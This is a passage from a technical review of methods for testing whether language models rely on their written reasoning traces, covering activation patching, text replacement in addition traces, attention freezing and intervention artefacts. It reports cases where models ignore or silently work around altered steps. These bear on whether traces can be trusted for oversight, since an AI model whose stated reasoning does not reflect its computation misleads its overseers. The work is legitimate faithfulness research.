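They measured the differences with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. If D is the average divergence between the two runs and L is the divergence that remains after a patch, then

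recovery = 1 − L/D

A recovery of 100% means the patched run makes the same predictions as the run with the other prompt, and 0% means the patch brought its predictions no closer to that run's. Unlike the mediation index, recovery measures the effect of the patch relative to the total effect of changing the prompt.

To decide where to patch, Im and colleagues trained a small network to adjust the hidden states in a middle layer so that the model's predictions under one prompt matched those under the other. They then estimated how much each adjustment contributed. In Gemma, a four-space indentation was the most frequent token among the top 5% of adjustments, and line breaks and asterisks also ranked high. Words from the question, such as "wrong" and "author", were prominent in both models.

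The adjustments come from the added network, so by themselves they don't show how the original model works. Im and colleagues tested the positions by patching the original model with its own states from the other run. One set of positions covered the question that follows the suggestion in the prompt ("Is the author in the wrong?" and the answer instructions). The other set was filler tokens. For Gemma, these were line breaks and indentation in the response. For DeepSeek, they were line breaks and punctuation in the response, plus the last line break of the prompt.

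| Patched positions | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| The more influential set alone | 11.4% (filler) | 11.3% (question) |
| Both sets | 16.2% | 19.3% |

As a control, they patched the same number of random tokens. The chosen positions recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as the random ones, depending on the model and the set.

The Gemma result for filler tokens is the most relevant to traces because those tokens are all in the response. A line break is the same token in both runs, so this result is a particularly clear case of the state route. For DeepSeek, adding the filler tokens to the question raised recovery by 8 percentage points, so they seem to matter in that model too.

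However, some of the recovery may be local, because a patched state also determines the prediction for the next token. After a line break, the model predicts how the next line begins, and the two prompts may lead to especially different predictions there. Patching the line breaks would then correct those predictions directly, without affecting the rest of the response. Random tokens in the middle of a phrase would be a weak control for this, because the next word is often obvious under either prompt. Measuring recovery only at unpatched positions would show whether the patches affect the rest of the response.

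There is some evidence that adjustments affect later text. In one Gemma response about a flight delay, a single adjustment at an indentation made the model more likely to write, later in the text, that the author was reacting to the attendants' poor "behavior" or "handling" instead of poor "service". But that adjustment came from the trained network, and the researchers selected the example.

The recovery rates also average over all the predictions in a response, most of which concern wording, so a recovery of 16% doesn't mean that the patch reversed 16% of the suggestion's effect on answers. In another example, patching the question and the filler tokens made Gemma more likely to write that it would "determine" rather than "choose" whether the author was in the wrong. Im and colleagues report that the final answer sometimes changes as well.

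Patching both sets left more than 80% of the difference in place, so most of the suggestion's influence must pass through other positions or layers, or go directly from the prompt to the prediction. Im and colleagues also studied a suggestion rather than an intermediate value, and didn't test whether line breaks can carry a partial sum in the same way.

The hidden state at a punctuation mark may also hold a copy of the value before it, which affects how one should patch a trace. If a researcher overwrites the hidden state only at the 4 in "B=4" and the answer stays the same, the comma that follows may still hold the value. Punctuation is also a poor control position, because overwriting it could remove a copy of the value and affect the answer as much as the patch under study does.

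## When the model compensates for the intervention

An intervention can also fail because the model reacts to it. Replacing a value in the trace makes it conflict with the surrounding text, and a model that normally relies on the written value may then stop doing so. The experiment would then alter the dependence it was meant to measure. Kang and colleagues at Brown University looked for this effect in a manuscript they submitted to COLM 2026, a language modelling conference. The manuscript was also Kang's master's project.

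### One wrong number in an addition

They gave GPT-OSS-20B two three-digit numbers and told it to add them stepwise in its trace, then output only the sum. The wording of its traces varied, so they built a standard trace from its usual format and filled in the numbers for 256 problems. For 111+435, the central part first breaks up the second number and then adds the pieces one at a time:

| Step | Content |
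|---|---|
| Breakdown | 111+400+30+5 |
| First sum | 111+400 = 511 |
| Second sum | 511+30 = 541 |
| Third sum | 541+5 = 546 |

The trace then gives the total, in a sentence that begins "So the sum is", and closes with a reminder to output only that number. Without the instruction to add step by step, the model tends to give the answer with no real working, so it could bypass the written steps throughout.

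The first experiment changed one number in the text, kept everything else the same, and looked at the model's next result. The new number came from a donor problem that differs from the original only in the hundreds digit of the second number, such as 111+535. In the example, the second sum becomes 611+30, so a model that uses the 611 should write 641.

On average, the model gave the counterfactual result 39.3% of the time, compared with nearly three quarters for the fine-tuned model that Zhu and colleagues tested. At the second sum, the rate was 21.1%. Even when the model only had to copy the total after "So the sum is", it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original. Kang and colleagues infer that, at least half the time, the model had already determined its answer independently of the trace. But the unaltered "541 + 5" comes right before the altered total,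 so the model could also have recovered the original sum from the trace.

These rates count only the most probable prediction. A model that always gave the counterfactual result a probability of 70% and the original 30% would score 100%, even though the original value influenced it every time. The researchers found that the model often gave some weight to both results in the same run, so it's better to record both probabilities than to classify each run as following the trace or ignoring it.

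### When the model can write its own correction

In the second experiment, the model continued freely after the altered number. The researchers used 12 positions in each of the 256 traces, which gave 3,072 continuations. Two of them labelled 60 by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all of them:

| What the model did | By hand (60) | By Claude (3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: pointed out the error and fixed it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
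| Follow-through: carried the error into the final answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: added a step that made the altered number fit the correct answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: calculated with the error, then gave the correct answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one recovery, the original sum was 252+175, and the intervention changed the 100 in the next step to 500. The model wrote "252 + 500 - 325", which equals the original sum, and then answered 427. In one override, the model carried an error through to a total of 601 but then gave the sum as 901, the correct answer. Both look like attempts to reach an answer that the model could get without the altered steps.

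An explicit correction is harder to interpret. After "112 + 100 = 812", the model may write "Wait" because it has checked the sum, which would be real use of the trace, or because 812 conflicts with an answer it already has. The text would look the same in both cases. Longer problems that the model can't solve directly would help tell them apart, because the model could still check a single sum but would have no finished answer to compare it with.

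Corrections also make the final answer alone a poor measure of whether a model uses its trace. The model may be using the trace whether it corrects an error or follows it, but its answer changes only if it follows the error. Neither case shows how the model would have used the unaltered trace, because the error has started a different line of reasoning.

The labels are fairly reliable but not independent. The researchers adjusted Claude's instructions until it agreed with them on 57 of the same 60 continuations, which came from only five addition problems. They also sampled just one continuation per altered trace. *Thought Branches* argues for sampling many, because a model can continue the same text in different ways. A harmless edit would also be a useful control. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) compares false statements with paraphrases and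 noise such as random characters, which helps distinguish a reaction to an error from a reaction to any interruption.

### Why early and late patches fail

In the third experiment, Kang and colleagues returned to fixed text and patched the hidden state of the 511 in "511 + 30" with that of the donor's 611, one layer at a time. The counterfactual result dominated only when they patched between layers 5 and 19. Earlier and later patches mostly left the original result in place.

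The update rule predicts the late failure even if the model doesn't compensate, because the position that produces the sum has already read the value at lower layers.

The early failure has a different cause. Patching the lowest layers is almost the same as replacing the text, so it should fail about as often as text replacement did. The remaining layers then process the 611 in a context where the previous number was 511, and its hidden state can reflect the mismatch. A middle-layer patch instead inserts a state that the model computed in a consistent trace, where 611 followed from 111+500. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model marks the altered number as suspect around layers 4 and 5, and that a middle-layer patch overwrites this mark.

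They tested this by patching all layers up to a given one. If success depended on leaving the early layers untouched, these cumulative patches should always fail. But the patches produced almost the same curve as the single-layer ones, which suggests that the model writes something into the hidden state of the altered number itself.

However, the donor's state may carry more than the number 611. The 30 already appears in the donor trace at that point, so a middle-layer state could contain the upcoming 641. The donor's own result and the counterfactual result are the same, as in Liang and Pan's swaps, so success in the middle layers may overstate how much the model calculates with the 611. With 111+545 as the donor, the patched model would still give 641 if the operand was transferred, but 651 if the result was.

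### Freezing the attention pattern

The fourth experiment avoids this problem because it changes only the written number and the model's attention. An attention head collects information for position t as a weighted sum,

o(t) = Σ p(t, i)·v(i)

where v(i) is what position i offers and p(t, i) is the weight that position t gives it. To freeze attention, the researcher replaces the weights p with weights saved from another run. The contents v still come from the current run, so an altered number can affect the result, but the model can't respond by attending to it less.

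Kang and colleagues saved the weights from 20 further addition problems, both with and without an altered number. They then imposed each set on all 256 altered problems. At the second sum, the results were:

| Attention weights | Counterfactual result |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| From runs with an altered number | 14.7% |
| From unaltered runs | 73.3% |

The middle row is the control. Weights from another problem never fit perfectly and could disrupt the model, but weights from altered runs fit equally badly and didn't raise the rate. The effect therefore depends on whether the weights came from a consistent trace. The researchers infer that the model detects the error and relies much less on the altered number than it would in an undisturbed run. If so, the 21.1% from text replacement seriously underestimates how much the model normally uses its trace.

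A similar shift occurs when a researcher deliberately disturbs a state. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports an experiment with a Gemma model whose prompt contained a false fact. Adding a steering vector at the false name reduced attention to it in later layers, and the model gave the true name from memory instead of copying the false one. The state of a token can therefore determine how much later positions use it.

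There is weaker evidence that the model specifically marks the altered number as doubtful. Kang and colleagues used a vector that earlier research had linked to backtracking as a direction for doubt. Subtracting it from the altered number's state at layer 12 raised the rate of counterfactual results from 21.1% to 56.6%, while adding it lowered the rate. Random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between altered and unaltered states was small and almost unrelated to the doubt vector. Subtracting the vector seems to make the model rely more on a number, but that doesn't show that the model had marked the number as doubtful. The researchers call this result inconclusive.

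Freezing attention also affects the results. Weights from unaltered runs generally raised the rate at other steps too, but where the model had to copy the total, frozen weights from both altered and unaltered runs lowered it. Kang and colleagues think that freezing damages several routes at once, and that more of the surviving routes lead to the original total. At the first sum, weights from altered runs generally made the model write random numbers that resembled either the original or the counterfactual result.

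### Other copies of the value

A simpler explanation is that the model finds the original value elsewhere. In the standard trace, 511 appears first as the result of 111+400 and then as the operand in 511+30. Changing only the operand leaves the result in place. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues changed these numbers in various combinations, along with the 400 in the breakdown (111+400+30+5) and the 400 in the first sum (111+400):

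| Numbers changed | Model writes 641 |
|---|---|
| Result | 9.4% |
| Operand | 21.1% |
| Result and operand | 100% |
| Operand and the 400 in the first sum | 52.7% |
| Operand and both 400s | 58.8% |
| Result and the 400 in the first sum | 0.4% |
| Result and both 400s | 19.5% |

When both copies were changed, the model wrote 641 in 100% of cases, even though the trace then read "111 + 400 = 611, 611 + 30", which contains an obvious arithmetic error and contradicts the question. This suggests that the model abandons a value when two copies of it disagree, and that an arithmetic error alone is not enough.

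The same thing happened with the final output. When the researchers changed only the total in the closing reminder, the model always gave the original answer. When they also changed the total after "So the sum is", it gave the altered answer in 99.2% of cases, even though the question and every earlier sum still supported the original. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model determines its answer before writing the steps and doesn't use them to produce it.

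The copies don't explain everything, though. If the model only chose between the result and the operand, the rates for changing each one alone should add up to about 100%. They add up to 30.5%, so something else must favour the original value when the two disagree. The written 400s are partly responsible, since changing them along with the operand raises the rate to 58.8%. Kang and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the question, and conclude that the model works out what the intermediate sum ought to be. The model may well use the question to choose between the two values, but it could do this by checking a single digit against the question, without knowing the final sum.

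A vote with fixed weights could also explain most of the table without a switch of mechanism, but not all of it. If the operand had four votes, the result three, the question two, and the two 400s one between them, changing the operand alone would lose by four votes to six, changing the operand and the result would win by seven to three, and changing the operand and both 400s would give a tie. The 0.4% doesn't fit, because changing the 400 in the first sum along with the result should add support for 641 instead of removing it. Fixed weights also can't explain why imposing the normal attention pattern raises the rate from 21.1% to 73.3%.

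The most plausible reading combines the two explanations. The trace contains several copies of the value, and when they disagree, the model changes how much attention it gives to each. This supports the claim that the intervention alters the mechanism, but the model only has to respond to mismatched numbers, not recognise tampering in general.

It is unclear how far the effect extends. At most steps, the model followed the altered number either nearly always or almost never with other prompts or with a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Kang and colleagues found a similar layer pattern for one step under a different prompt, but they report the frozen-attention test only for GPT-OSS-20B's stepwise traces.

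### Repair inside the network

Compensation can also happen between layers, without a second copy in the text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts and measured how each later layer's contribution to the top answer changed.

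A later attention layer often contributed more than it had before the intervention. Some feed-forward networks near the end, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

A small example from the paper shows how this can hide a cause completely. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally supplies the value u and the backup f supplies 0. If the researcher sets x to 0 and f then supplies u instead, y doesn't change:

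| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | u | 0 | u |
| x removed, backup responds | 0 | u | u |
| x removed, backup held at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judging by the second row, x would seem unimportant, even though it supplied the whole output in the normal run. The third row shows the direct effect of x, because everything else is kept as it was in the normal run. Freezing attention works similarly, but it holds only the attention weights at their normal values and lets the rest of the network respond.

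In McGrath's study, the replacement mechanism performed the same function as the original. Kang and colleagues argue that their case matters more to anyone reading a trace, because a single wrong number is enough to make the model compensate in a way that moves it away from the written steps.

Some of this correction also happens in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, and a layer's correction varied with the strength of the previous layer's contribution. Numbers and punctuation were among the tokens with the most corrections. Such correction is a particular concern for steering, because the next layer may remove part of the added vector. A patch that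 replaces the whole state should be affected less, because the next layer processes the donor's state much as it did in the donor run.

### Effects that the patch creates

The opposite mistake is to credit a hidden state with an effect that exists only because of the patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when a researcher replaces only one direction of a state. If v is a direction of length 1, such a patch sets

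h ← h + (v·h̃ − v·h)·v

A hidden state might have two coordinates. The first differs between the runs but affects no later layer. The second could change the answer but is 0 in both runs, so it normally has no effect. If the base state is (−1, 0) and the donor state is (1, 0), their difference along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 is √2, so patching along v adds (1, 1) to the base state, giving (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active and can produce the donor's answer, although it was inactive in both runs. Patching the whole state would give (1, 0) and correctly show no effect.

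This illusion matters for experiments that patch only part of a hidden state, such as the directions that identify an entity. Makelov and colleagues found it in the inner activations of feed-forward networks in real models, and argue that the hidden states passed between layers are less prone to it. A simple check is to compare the partial patch with a patch of the whole state. If only the partial patch works, it may have activated a pathway that is normally inactive.

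Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, treat this as part of a wider problem, in which interventions create states that the model never produces on its own. They found such states with three common methods, including adding the difference between two averages, which is how Cox and colleagues steered answers towards yes or no. In one constructed network, adding the difference changes the output from class B to class A, but for one input it does so only through a unit that is inactive for every natural example of A. The result seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis, but it doesn't show how the network normally produces A.

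An unnatural state is harmless if it differs from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore, because those differences can't affect the output. But Grant and colleagues also describe dormant changes, which have no effect in the contexts a researcher tests but alter the output in another context. They recommend reporting how far the patched states lie from natural ones and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

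A whole state copied from a donor run can conflict with the states around it in the base run, even though the model produced it naturally. For example, no ordinary trace contains a state for 611 right after one that encodes the sum as 511. Matched problems reduce such conflicts but can't remove them, because the donor must differ from the base run somewhere.

### Comparing interventions on the same trace

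Each intervention distorts the result in its own way, so it helps to apply several to the same problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, using lookup puzzles of two to six steps about invented names. Each model wrote its own traces, and the researchers changed the entity in one step, either by replacing the text or by patching its hidden states. The model then continued freely. The researchers counted the intervention as a success only if the model gave the counterfactual answer, which they had worked out in advance.

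For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Intervention | Counterfactual answer |
|---|---|
| Replace the entity in the text | 88.2% |
| Patch the entity at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the entity at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch random positions | 8.9–12.5% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |

The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, as expected once information about the entity has reached later positions. The early failure seen in GPT-OSS-20B did not occur. In these traces, each intermediate entity appears as a separate step, whereas the addition trace repeats each partial sum immediately, so an altered entity may be contradicted less directly.

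Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text replacement overstates how much a model uses its steps, and that its results should be treated as an upper limit. On matched items, 111 answers changed only after text replacement and 14 only after patching. But patching may understate this use. After a patch at layer 8, later positions can still get the original name from the lower layers, and when two names differ in length, the patch covers only part of one. In GPT-OSS-20B, middle-layer patches succeeded far more often than text replacement, so neither method gives a reliable upper limit.

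The combination of results is more informative than either rate:

| Text replacement | Middle-layer patch | Explanations to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The model uses the value, or the intervention has activated an unusual route |
| Fails | Works | The model rejects the contradictory text, or the donor state carries more than the value |
| Works | Fails | The model reads the value at lower layers, or the patch missed some of its tokens |
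| Fails | Fails | Bypass, another copy, internal repair, or a badly placed patch |

The researcher needs to patch several layers to choose between the explanations in a row. A curve that starts high and falls suggests that the model reads the value early. One that rises and then falls suggests that the early layers react to a contradiction. Averaging over all layers would hide both patterns.

Other copies need a separate test, like the one on the two 511s. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies a related idea to whole steps, adding small random offsets to the numbers in a step and to those in its context. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) identifies the format of the ending as a confound in studies that judge a step's importance by how much corrupting it lowers accuracy.

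Cutting off attention to a step cannot replace these tests, because later steps may still contain information from it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the attention weights on one part of the trace to zero and rescales the remaining weights. As the paper acknowledges, this leaves later parts unchanged, although removing the earlier part would also have altered them.

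If all these interventions leave the answer unchanged, a bypass becomes more likely, but the researcher should first check that the procedure can detect a dependence at all. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patch on the prompt provides this check because it changes a fact that the model must use. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a null result with a similar safeguard. Two versions of a model each received traces from both versions for 100 addition problems, to test whether later training had changed how the model uses a trace. The choice of trace clearly affected the answers, so the procedure could detect an influence. The two versions responded in much the same way, and the paper reports only that it did not detect a difference between them.
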